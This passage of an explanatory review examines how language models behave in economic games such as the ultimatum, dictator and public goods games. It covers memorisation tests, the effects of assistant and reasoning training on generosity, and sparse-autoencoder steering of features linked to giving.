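In the changed-payoff version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects gets 40 points instead of nothing, so she maximizes her points by rejecting any offer below 40. At first Bin Tareaf let the models make the offers, but seven of the nine models then tested never faced an offer between 30 and 40. Only offers in that range can show whether a responder follows the payoffs or the remembered human threshold of about a third, because both rules reject lower offers and accept higher ones.

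He therefore gave every responder the fixed list of nine offers described earlier:

| Offer | Points for accepting | Points for rejecting | Following the payoffs | Following the remembered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 25 or 30 | 10 to 30 | 40 | Reject | Reject |
| 33 | 33 | 40 | Reject | Accept |
| 37 | 37 | 40 | Reject | Accept |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | Either | Accept |
| 45 or 50 | 45 or 50 | 40 | Accept | Accept |

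A responder who accepts 33 gives up 7 points, and one who accepts 37 gives up 3. These losses are small, but a player who compares the two numbers it is shown can easily avoid them.

The next table shows how each model's threshold changed when rejecting began to pay 40 points. Bin Tareaf seems to define the threshold as the highest offer a model usually rejects, so a threshold of 30 means the model rejects 30 and accepts 33.

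| Model | Average offer as proposer | Threshold as responder |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 20% | At 37, as the new payoffs require |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | Rose from 25 to 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | Rose from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | Fell from 33 to 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | Fell from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | None in the ordinary game, then 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | None; accepted every offer in both games |
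| Phi-3 mini | 49% | None in the new game; rejections few and irregular |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | None in the new game; rejections few and irregular |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | No change; rejected nearly everything in the ordinary game |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | No change; rejected nearly everything in the ordinary game |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | No change |

R1-Distill was the only model in the study with reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Its choices fitted the new payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% for all twelve models.

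The 61% is lower than the score of a program that rejected every offer. Six of the nine offers are below 40, so that program would be right 67% of the time, counting acceptance as the right answer at 40. A program that followed the remembered threshold would be wrong only at 33 and 37 and would score 78%, above the 70% that Bin Tareaf set as the mark of following the payoffs. The offer at which a model switches from rejecting to accepting is therefore more informative than its score, and he mainly relies on it too.

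He judges that Qwen2.5-7B moved its threshold only part of the way. But a responder loses nothing by rejecting 40. If the model reliably rejected offers up to 40 and accepted higher ones, it earned as much as R1-Distill, and two models passed.

Several of the other models made choices that seem to reflect neither recall of human behavior nor attention to their own payoffs. Gemma 2 offered 22% as proposer but rejected nearly every offer up to an even split as responder, so it would have rejected its own offers. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers, including offers of 10 when it could have had 40. (The paper describes it as giving up 40 for 10 in all 540 games, but only a ninth of the offers were for 10.)

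### Calculation, fairness and memory

A model that passes this test has used the numbers in the prompt, but the test doesn't show whether it is selfish or fair. Suppose a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, as in the ordinary game. A selfish responder rejects 37 and is willing to accept 40. Now take a responder who dislikes inequality, with an α (dislike of being behind) of 0.5 and a β (dislike of being ahead) of 0.3. The values she puts on her options are:

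accept 37: 37 − 0.5 × 26 = 24

accept 40: 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30

reject: 40 − 0.3 × 40 = 28

She also rejects 37 and accepts 40, so R1-Distill's choices fit her as well as they fit a selfish player. The two players would choose differently in the ordinary game, where she rejects offers below 25 and the selfish player accepts 10.

The test can also make a preference look like a failure to calculate. A responder who wanted the largest total would accept every offer in both versions, because accepting produces 100 points between the two players and rejecting produces at most 40. Bin Tareaf writes that only a threshold that moves with the incentive is evidence of anything like a preference over outcomes, but this responder has a clear preference and no threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions. It may simply accept whatever it is offered, but its choices alone can't rule out a preference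 for the largest total.

Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B's threshold of 30 the clearest example of a memorised boundary, because it is close to the human threshold and differs from the one the payoffs imply. But the model had no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memorised boundary ought to appear because that is the version the literature describes.

If having no threshold means that the model accepted every offer in the ordinary game, a small concern for the proposer would explain the pattern better. Suppose the responder values each of the proposer's points at 12% of one of her own. An offer of 30 is then worth 30 + 0.12 × 70 = 38.4 to her, less than the 40 she gets for rejecting. An offer of 33 is worth 33 + 0.12 × 67 = 41.0, so she accepts. She accepts every offer in the ordinary game because rejecting leaves both players with nothing.

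Only weights between about 10.5% and 14% produce a threshold of exactly 30, so the fit may be a coincidence. Paying 60 points for a rejection would help to test this, because the responder with a weight of 12% would then demand at least 55, while a remembered threshold would stay near 30.

Recall better explains another of Qwen3-32B's results. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best in every round. The model always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected 32% of the time in the tenth and last. In the ordinary game, people often defect at the end because their partner can no longer punish them. Here defecting only lowered the model's score, so it was probably following that familiar pattern.

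How far these results apply to other models is uncertain. The study is a preprint by a single author, and no independent analyst has checked the code. R1-Distill completed only three runs of each standard one-shot game, half as many as the other models, and one model is too few to show whether reasoning training caused its success. Bin Tareaf also switched off the optional reasoning in the Qwen3 models, which might have done better with it on. He posted an analysis plan online three hours before the first run, but its pass marks for the changed-payoff tests were only for other games.

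The new payoffs also have no human comparison. Some people might accept 37 out of habit, or because they don't want to leave the proposer with nothing for the sake of 3 points. So the test can show which models responded to the payoffs, but not whether they responded as people would.

### What GPT-4 expected of human dictators

Another way to test for recall is to ask a model to predict the results of published experiments, as Capraro and colleagues did with GPT-4. GPT-4 overestimated the average gift in 74 of the 94 standard dictator experiments.

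GPT-4 correctly predicted that gifts would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it got the sizes of the clusters wrong. It expected 22% of people to give nothing and 16% to give half, but in the 41 experiments with detailed results, 35% gave nothing and 26% gave half. The errors were larger in unusual versions of the game. When dictators could also take money, GPT-4 predicted that they would give money on average, but on average they took it. In the all-or-nothing game with the verb "boost", it expected 37% to choose the altruistic option, but only 5% did.

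A model that was recalling published results should do better on papers that were probably in its training text. Capraro and colleagues repeated the analysis using only papers that were online before 2021, when they say GPT-4's training text ended, and the overestimate remained. Accuracy also wasn't significantly related to a paper's citation count, although well-known results should be the easiest to recall. A sample of this size could miss a small effect, but GPT-4 clearly wasn't just recalling the published results.

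It seems instead to have drawn on a rough version of the literature and overestimated how generous people are. A model that answers by predicting what a typical person would do can therefore give too much, even without recalling any result correctly. The published version of the study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), added GPT-4o and found the same overestimate.

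The researchers also tried Bard and Bing Chat, which did much worse than GPT-4. They often misunderstood the question or kept repeating their errors, so their failures are weak evidence of how they predicted people would behave.

### A model trained to imitate people

Models predict human choices much better when researchers train them specifically to imitate those choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes one such model, Centaur. It is Llama 3.1 70B trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. The training adjusted only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and scored the model only on how well it predicted what the participants did.

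The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured how much probability each model gave to the choices these people actually made, using the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions. It can be converted into a typical probability with the formula

probability = e^(−average negative log-likelihood).

Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, equivalent to assigning a probability of 64% to each choice people made. The score was 0.58 (56%) for the unmodified Llama and 0.56 (57%) for specialised psychological models. Llama's training data presumably included a great deal about psychology, but this evidently didn't make it a good predictor of individual choices. Further training improved its predictions in every experiment.

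Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did even in experiments it had not seen. In these, the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option to a task that had offered two, or tested logical reasoning, a subject they had deliberately left out of the training. Centaur also did well in an economic game that was not in its training data.

In an experiment with four well-known economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time, but was right 35% of the time about an artificial player whose moves had similar overall statistics. People in the original experiment had also been better at predicting human players. Binz and colleagues treat this as a sign that Centaur had learned something particular to human behavior, though it also means that Centaur can't predict every kind of player well.

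Centaur, a model trained only to imitate people, can predict their choices in tasks it has never seen. This complicates the data-leakage argument and the remedy Barrie and Törnberg suggest, a completely new game that might show whether models behave like people without copying known results. Humanlike play in such a game would rule out a memorised result, but the model could still be imitating people.

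The same problem affects the changed-payoff test. A model that imitates people well would probably predict that a sensible person rejects 37 points when rejecting pays 40. R1-Distill's choices show that it responded to the new payoffs, but it could have done so either to get more points for itself or to answer as a sensible person would.

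## What assistant training and step-by-step reasoning change

People give away about 28% of their money as dictators, while many chatbots give close to half. Copying human choices doesn't explain this well, because a model that copied people would often keep everything, but GPT-4 gave exactly $50 in every session. Einwiller and colleagues say the causes could include biases from training, a lack of any self-interest, and a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer. Assistant training could produce both the biases and the habit.

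### How ratings could produce an even split

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the two steps that usually turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that people rank highest.

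Training on raters' preferences can affect how a model plays the dictator game even if the raters never see one. If they generally prefer answers that sound considerate and fair, the model may become more considerate in all kinds of situations, including when a prompt asks it to share $100.

The same training can also make a model's answers less varied. In its standard form, developers reward the model for preferred answers but penalise it for moving too far from its earlier ones. The ideal result is that each answer's new probability is proportional to

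old probability × e^(reward / k),

where k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model copied the human dictators in Capraro and colleagues' 41 detailed experiments, of whom 35% gave nothing and 26% gave half. If an even split earns a reward 3k higher than any other answer, its weight grows about twentyfold. The trained model then gives half in 88% of its answers and nothing in 6%. With an advantage of 5k, it gives half 98% of the time.

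If raters consistently prefer one answer, training could reduce a varied set of answers to that one. But this is only a calculation, and a base model might already give half most of the time. In the six-country study, 51% of people gave half.

### The same model before and after training

The obvious way to test the effect of assistant training is to give the games to a base model and to the assistant that developers made from it. No published study seems to have done this with the standard dictator or ultimatum game. The closest experiment includes a modified trust game, and its results go against the idea that assistant training makes models generous.

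*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open-weight models at three stages: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. The models, which included OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In the trust game, an investor chose whether to invest while two trustees stated whether they would return a fixed amount.

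When the models could see the last 40 rounds, those from both later training stages cooperated less on average than the base models in the trust game and five other games. The gap was especially large in a donation game, in which each of three players could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. Base models donated about 54% of the time, compared with 14% after supervised fine-tuning and 10% after further training.

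However, a rate of 54% in a choice between two options is close to chance, so it isn't good evidence of kindness. The base models also donated as often when the total benefit to the others was 2.4 times the cost as when it was 1.1 times. A player who cared about the others should donate less often when the donation does less good. Part of the gap comes from the repeated play. Each model's partners were copies of itself, so once some of them stopped cooperating, the rest had a reason to stop too.

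Liu and colleagues compare the two trained stages on single decisions, which are closer to a dictator game. The further training raised contributions to a common pot by about 9 percentage points, but lowered donations by only 2 points and cooperation in the trust game by 4, and the last two effects varied a lot between model families. If ratings make models generous in general, donations should have risen too. But the further training differed between models. DeepSeekMath's, for example, was designed to improve its mathematics.

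In another test, the researchers told the models either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. A selfish trustee has no reason to return anything in the last round. But cooperation in the trust game averaged 74% in the last round and 75% when more rounds were likely, and the difference was small at every stage of training. The prospect of later gains evidently had little effect on these models' repayments.

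Two other before-and-after comparisons give little support to a simple link between training and kindness. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested OLMo 3 on moral dilemmas and found that preference training made the model about one percentage point more likely to choose the option that benefited itself. Kumar and colleagues used trust games to test models given extra training on documents about AI users, not on ratings. The original OLMo 3.1 32B sent a stranger $2.30, less than the copy trained on documents about helpful users and more than the copy trained on documents about exploitative users. With Qwen3-32B, both copies sent more than the original.

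### What training does to predictions about people

Some studies ask models to predict people's choices instead of playing the games themselves. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base models and assistants from families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In one task, which resembles a repeated ultimatum game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round, and the model predicts whether a person will accept. The base model predicted better than the assistant in 75 of the 79 valid comparisons.

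In one-shot games, the assistants usually predicted people better, and their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training shifts predictions from what people do towards what people should do. Here "should" can mean either what is fair or what game theory prescribes, and the two can conflict. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, but few raters would consider that kind. Assistant training may therefore strengthen both standards, and the wording of the prompt may determine which one the model follows.

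Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar loss of accuracy in Qwen, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 models across hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The trained models' most likely answers also matched people's less often, so the loss didn't come only from less varied answers. Centaur shows that such a loss isn't inevitable.

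### Giving with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) report that models usually became less cooperative when they reasoned before answering.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o played the same public goods game as in Mei and colleagues' study, except that each of the four players had 100 points and had to contribute all or none of them. Contributing left a player 50 points worse off and gave the other three 150 between them. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to list five or six reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

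The content of the reasoning steps may matter more than their number. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt contained no instruction to pursue its own interest.

Li and Shirado then compared four models that answered directly with four reasoning counterparts, again with 100 trials each. All eight are weaker than the leading models of late 2026. In the dictator game, the model had 100 points and its partner had none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other, who received double.

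| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Average dictator gift | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

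Dictator gifts fell in every pair, but no reasoning model came close to giving nothing on average. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% on average, the same as the usual human figure, though its answers stayed close to that number while people's vary widely.

The average for o1 combines two different answers. It gave nothing in 16% of trials, so its gifts in the other 84% must have averaged 50 points. The spread of its answers is also what one would expect if all of those gifts were exactly 50. Reasoning apparently didn't change o1's usual answer, but sometimes led it to keep everything.

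Reasoning may have caused the much larger drops in the other games by changing what the models expected of their partners, without reducing their concern for them. If a player in the prisoner's dilemma gives and the partner doesn't, the player ends with nothing and the partner with 300. If neither gives, both keep 100. A player who dislikes inequality would therefore keep the points if it expected the partner to do the same. Among the three games, such expectations are irrelevant only in the dictator game.

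Most of the pairs also compare separate models, which may differ in more than reasoning. The exception is Claude, which the researchers tested with extended thinking off and on. With thinking on, it gave about 9 points less as dictator but still cooperated almost every time in the other two games. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in those games even without reasoning.

The results for ultimatum responders were mixed. The smallest offer that o1 would accept averaged 7 points, compared with 10 for GPT-4o, but this difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's minimum was 22 points, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3, and Claude's minimum was also higher with thinking on. These increases don't fit a general move towards selfishness.

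The loss of cooperation can reduce the reasoning models' own earnings. In a ten-round version of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

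### Whether people give more when they decide quickly

Li and Shirado borrowed their title from a 2012 *Nature* paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who found that people contributed more to a public good when they decided faster. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they have time to think.

Later experiments have cast doubt on this. In a replication project led by Samantha Bouwmeester (2017), 21 laboratories told some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait. When all participants were included, the hurried group contributed 0.4 percentage points less than the other group. When only those who kept to the time limits were included, as in the original analysis, the hurried group contributed about 10 points more. But about two thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline, and those who met it may have been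 more cooperative to begin with.

Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies found that people cooperated more when experimenters encouraged them to rely on intuition. For dictator games, though, *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) pooled 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants and found an average effect close to zero.

The effect in language models is much larger and clearer than any effect in people. Li and Shirado describe the two as parallel, but a disputed human effect can't explain the models' behavior. They suggest that human feedback trained the models to cooperate quickly, while reasoning methods carried over a competitive approach from programs that beat people at poker. The feedback explanation is plausible but untested, and the poker explanation is quite speculative.

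### Sadness and stakes in reasoning models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether sadness, an emotion irrelevant to the choice, makes models more generous. It shouldn't if reasoning simply makes them selfish. The study used small Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 models, several of them with reasoning on and off. As dictators, the models divided sums of $5 to $15 in whole dollars. The researchers induced sadness either by describing it in the prompt or by steering the model's internal activity.

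Both methods of inducing sadness led the reasoning models to give more, in line with some experiments on people. The effects on models without reasoning were weaker and less consistent. Most models also rejected more unfair ultimatum offers when the researchers induced sadness or disgust. These experiments compared sad answers with neutral ones, so they don't show whether reasoning by itself leads models to give less.

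Reasoning did make the models more consistent in other decisions. Without an induced emotion, Qwen3-4B almost always chose the option with the higher average payoff when offered a gamble or a sure amount. But it would sell everyday objects such as a mug for $5.17 on average, although it would pay $7.89 to buy them. People typically ask more to sell than they would pay to buy. Tak and colleagues suspect that training to be helpful taught the model to charge a "fair" price. If so, habits from assistant training can persist even when a model reasons step by step.

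When the prompt described an emotion, the model's written reasoning calmly considered how someone who felt it would act, but the reasoning sounded emotional when the researchers induced the emotion by steering the model.

### Why reasoning lowers gifts

The reasoning models' choices don't fit a consistent selfish aim. They still gave 28% to 42% as dictators, and two of them demanded more as responders. Li and Shirado also found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more points to contribute, although multiplying all the payoffs by the same number shouldn't matter to a player who only wants the most points. These results count against the reading that the even split was only a first reaction and that reasoning reveals a selfish aim the model had all along.

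Reasoning may also replace a social habit with textbook game theory. This fits o1's switch from giving half to giving nothing, and GPT-5 mini's explanations of its very low ultimatum offers. The only reasoning-trained model in Bin Tareaf's changed-payoff test also followed the new payoffs most closely. Developers often teach models to reason by training them on problems with a correct answer, and in a game-theory exercise that answer usually maximises the player's own payoff. But the textbook answer for a dictator is to give nothing, so this explanation fits o1's occasional zeros better than DeepSeek-R1's steady gifts of about 28 points.

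Alternatively, reasoning may change which character the model plays. The model may answer directly as the helpful assistant but sound more like an economics student or a participant trying to win when it writes a long analysis. A model that writes the step "ensure self-interest" seems to be giving itself such a role, and the sadness prompts show that a reasoning model will readily act out a state described to it. The weakness of this explanation is that almost any result would fit some character.

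Textbook reasoning probably explains most of the drop in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. For dictator gifts, the evidence doesn't clearly favour it over a change of character. An experimenter could test the two explanations by telling the same model to reason as a charity worker in some trials and as an investor in others, and multiplying each gift by four. The number of reasoning steps would stay the same. A model that followed the textbook for selfish players would give nothing in either role. If only the role mattered, the charity worker would give more than the investor, but neither would respond to the multiplier. A model with a stable concern for the recipient would respond to the multiplier in both roles.

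## Internal features that change how much a model gives

Changing the prompt can show when a model gives, but several explanations usually fit the result. Researchers can also change the model's internal activity while keeping the prompt fixed, much as Knoch and colleagues disrupted part of the brain in responders who faced the same offers as everyone else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small assistant model far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They found internal features that strongly affect how much the model gives, but it is less clear that those features amount to a prosocial motive.

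### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each one passes on a list of 4,096 numbers for every word or word fragment in the prompt. These lists, the model's internal activity, are hard to interpret because the model represents far more than 4,096 concepts, so each number helps represent many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a list in a more readable form. It has a large dictionary of features, each of which is a fixed pattern across the 4,096 numbers. For any given list, it picks out a few features and gives each a strength, so that together they roughly reproduce the list:

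**internal activity ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + … + a constant**

"Autoencoder" means the network learns by reproducing its own input, and "sparse" means nearly all the strengths are zero. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, each feature tends to stand for something fairly specific. The features have no names, so researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it or from the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Zhang and colleagues used a dictionary with 262,144 features per layer, about 8.4 million in total.

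In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had the larger Llama 3.3 70B play the responder in an ultimatum game. The active features included "Game theory concepts involving cooperation versus competition" and "Descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies". Another language model, Claude, wrote these labels, and they may be inaccurate. If they are right, Llama identified the prompt as an experiment, which is a premise of the data-leakage argument.

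### From one changed word to 2,048 features

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama to divide $100 with another player and answer with a whole number. They described the model as "a decision maker", "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker", and kept the prompts otherwise identical.

The researchers calculated the average gift from the probabilities of the model's ten most likely outputs, rather than by drawing repeated answers. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 80% to giving $50, 12% to $40 and 8% to $20, its average gift is $46.40. Llama gave an average of 46.4% of the money with no persona, 49.1% as a generous decision maker and 22.1% as a selfish one.

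The word "generous" raised the gift by less than 3 points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24. That drop accounts for about 90% of the difference between the two, so the features behind the difference may have more to do with suppressing generosity than with producing it.

To find these features, the researchers compared the model's internal activity just before it answered the generous and selfish prompts, and measured how closely each feature's pattern matched the difference. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts that used other sums (such as $20 and $128), other adjectives (such as "prosocial" and "egoistic"), or slightly different wording. They kept the features that were active in every pair and always pointed the same way, then selected the 2,048 that contributed most (0.024% of all features).

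This procedure removes features that respond to only one sum or one adjective. But in every pair, the generous character names a larger number than the selfish one, so the selected features could represent the recipient's welfare, the described character or the answer itself.

### Swapping activity between the two conditions

The researchers then tested whether the features affect the gift. They ran the generous prompt again, but replaced the strengths of the selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt, a method called activation patching. If the changed word affects the gift through these features, the gift should fall towards the 22.1% given under the selfish prompt.

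They had also sorted the features by the kinds of questions that activate them. Half of their 180 test questions called for quick judgements, for example about stereotypes or whether a film review was positive. The other half needed several steps, as in school mathematics. Each feature received a score:

**score = (multi-step questions − quick questions) / (multi-step questions + quick questions)**

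Each count is the number of questions on which the feature was active, so a feature active on 20 multi-step questions and 5 quick ones scores 0.6. The researchers found 983 features active often enough to classify. They called the highest-scoring third "System 2", psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking, and the lowest-scoring third "System 1", the term for fast, intuitive thinking.

| Features swapped into the generous condition | Number of features | Fall in the gift, in percentage points | Gift after the swap |
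|---|---|---|---|
| All selected features | 2,048 | 18.6 | 30.5% |
| Multi-step and quick-judgement features | 655 | 18.8 | 30.3% |
| Multi-step features only | 328 | 10.3 | 38.8% |
| Quick-judgement features only | 327 | 1.0 | 48.1% |
| Random sample of unclassified features | 327 | 0.5 | 48.6% |

Swapping all the features closed about 69% of the gap in gifts between the generous and selfish conditions, and swaps in the opposite direction gave similar results. This is good evidence that the features help cause the gap.

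Zhang and colleagues conclude that the multi-step features influence the final answer more directly, but that doesn't mean the model deliberates about fairness. These features are more common in later layers, where the model has fewer steps left to undo a change. Mathematics questions also contain many numbers, so features that help the model choose a number probably ended up in the multi-step group. One feature in this group, in layer 23, promotes the outputs "split" and "50", and another, in layer 28, promotes "zero" and "0".

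Swapping the quick-judgement features lowers the gift by 1.0 point on its own, but by 8.5 points once the multi-step features have already been swapped. Swapping both groups together lowers it by 18.8 points, more than the 11.3 points their separate effects add up to. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a more extreme case in Qwen3-1.7B. The model could still write a recipe when they suppressed any one of three features, but produced placeholder text when they suppressed all three.

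Even swapping all 1,393 unclassified features had little effect. Most of these features were rarely active on any of the test questions, and a feature specific to generosity would probably be among them. The influential features are also active on questions about mathematics, stereotypes or film reviews, so the size of the model's gift seems to depend mainly on general-purpose features.

### Steering other games

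Zhang and colleagues then built a steering direction from the differences in the 655 classified features and added it while the model answered a neutral prompt:

**steered activity = original activity + strength × (generous − selfish difference)**

A positive strength concentrated the answers on an even split, and a negative strength moved them towards zero. Larger strengths had larger effects.

The researchers also used the same direction in the ultimatum game, a public goods game, the investor's role in a trust game, and dictator games that multiplied the gift by 4 or 0.25. Adding the direction raised offers, contributions and investments, and subtracting it lowered them. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the direction added and 2.8% with it subtracted.

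This transfer is the study's best evidence for a shared internal cause. If the direction encoded only the answer to one famous game, it should not have more than doubled an investment in another. However, the prompts are very similar, since they all describe other players and ask for a whole number, and in most of them a larger number is more generous.

As a placebo test, the researchers applied the direction to three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Steering hardly changed the model's answers. One question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The correct answer is $1. Another asks how long a lily patch that doubles in size every day takes to cover half a lake if it covers the whole lake in 8 days. The correct answer is 7 days.

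The direction therefore doesn't simply raise or lower every number. But each puzzle has one correct answer, while in the games the model chooses an amount from a range. A direction that made the model choose half of the available amount might not change its answers to the puzzles.

Two other tasks, neither involving another player, come closer to ruling this out. In one, the model divided $100 between a safe asset and a risky one, and in the other, between money today and a larger amount in a year. Steering evidently changed these choices too, because Zhang and colleagues relate the results to evidence that people's preferences about risk, time and other matters can be correlated. Such a correlation may explain the results, but a direction that represented only another player's welfare would not be expected to change how the model invests its own money.

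### Welfare, character or an even split

Llama's unsteered choices don't fit a stable concern for both players' welfare. It gave away 46.4% of its money as dictator, where giving didn't increase the players' combined money, but sent only 16.4% as investor, where each dollar sent increased the combined money by two dollars and the other player might return some.

Suppose an investor dislikes inequality enough to split $100 evenly as dictator, and the trustee starts with nothing. If she expects nothing back, she should send $25, which leaves both players with $75. If she expects the trustee to return a third of the tripled money, she should send $50, which leaves both with $100. An investor who wanted the largest combined payoff would send all $100. Llama's average of $16.40 is below all three amounts. It may have treated the trust game as a risky investment, or its answers may partly reflect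 the memorized result that a selfish investor sends nothing.

The steered model behaved more consistently across the games, but this could be because steering gave it a more consistent character. Adding a direction built from the words "generous" and "selfish" may have much the same effect as adding those words to the prompt, as may also be true of Cook and colleagues' control vector.

A gradual response to stronger steering doesn't show that the steering direction represents a motive, because examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Fan and colleagues put examples of responders' decisions in the prompt for Llama 3.3 70B and varied how many of the responders accepted. This moved the model's own acceptance threshold between about 10 and 40 tokens out of 100.

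The ultimatum responder's choices could help distinguish concern for others from a preference for equal shares. If a steering direction represented concern for the proposer, adding it should make the responder accept lower offers, because a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing. If it represented a norm of equal shares, or a tendency to answer "half", the responder should demand offers closer to half.

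Fan and colleagues treat a willingness to accept low offers as altruism. In their experiment, an altruistic persona lowered the model's acceptance threshold from about 30 tokens to 10. They also built a steering direction from the difference between the model's activity when it accepted offers and when it rejected them, labelling the acceptances "high altruism". Steering with this direction changed the threshold, as expected, because the direction was built from those decisions. But a selfish responder accepts low offers too, so the result is weak evidence about altruism.

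### Ma's changes to gender

*Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) also altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B in a dictator game, but did not describe anyone as generous or selfish. Each prompt gave the model a gender and an age, and stated whether it would meet the recipient afterwards. In some prompts it could only give money, and in others it could also take money. Both players started with $20, and the dictator had another $20 to share.

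The model correctly calculated both players' final amounts in 571 of 1,000 trials. It gave half of the extra money in 65% of these trials and nothing in the rest, an average of about 32%. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 46.4% with much the same model, which shows how much the gift depends on the prompt. The odds of giving were 2.9 times higher when the model could only give than when it could also take, and 2.3 times higher when it would meet the recipient. Gender and age had no significant effect.

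To find an internal direction for gender, Ma subtracted the model's average activity for male personas from its average for female ones, then removed any overlap with the other variables. Ma kept only the part of this direction that lay along a "decision" direction, the difference between the model's activity when it gave $10, half the money, and when it gave nothing. The decision direction comes from the model's choices, which is an advantage over Zhang and colleagues' use of a described character. But it still contrasts giving half with giving nothing, so it can't distinguish concern for the recipient from a rule of halving.

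Ma added the resulting steering vector at 61 strengths in each of 31 layers and ran 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations. A female persona had a statistically significant effect on the chance of giving in 320 combinations. The effect was positive in 315 of these, including many where Ma had steered away from "female". The correlation between steering strength and the size of the effect was below 0.05.

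Chance explains the pattern more simply than Ma's suggestion that the model's representations interact in complicated ways. Without steering, the estimated effect was 0.21 on the regression's scale, with a standard error of about 0.19. If steering changed nothing and the true effect were 0.21, about a fifth of the repetitions would show a significant positive effect and almost none a significant negative one, which is close to what Ma found.

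The design also made the steering unlikely to change the effect of gender. Ma apparently added the same direction to male and female personas, which should raise or lower both groups' gifts and leave the difference between them roughly the same. The average gift would have been a better measure of whether the steering worked. Ma's results are therefore weak evidence that steering can control the influence of gender, although Ma claims in the abstract that it can alter such influences substantially.

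### Comparisons with self-control and guilt

Zhang and colleagues found that features that promote words such as "split", "half" and "equal" belong mostly to the multi-step group. They connect this with theories of cognitive control, in which people need deliberate effort to overcome selfish impulses.

The comparison isn't convincing. With a neutral prompt, Llama already gave almost half, so it showed no selfish impulse to overcome. It also answered with only a number, without written reasoning. In Li and Shirado's experiments, dictators gave less when they reasoned, the opposite of what this account would suggest. The word lists also include "50" as a fairness word and "0" as a self-interested one, so the grouping may partly reflect which features help the model work with numbers.

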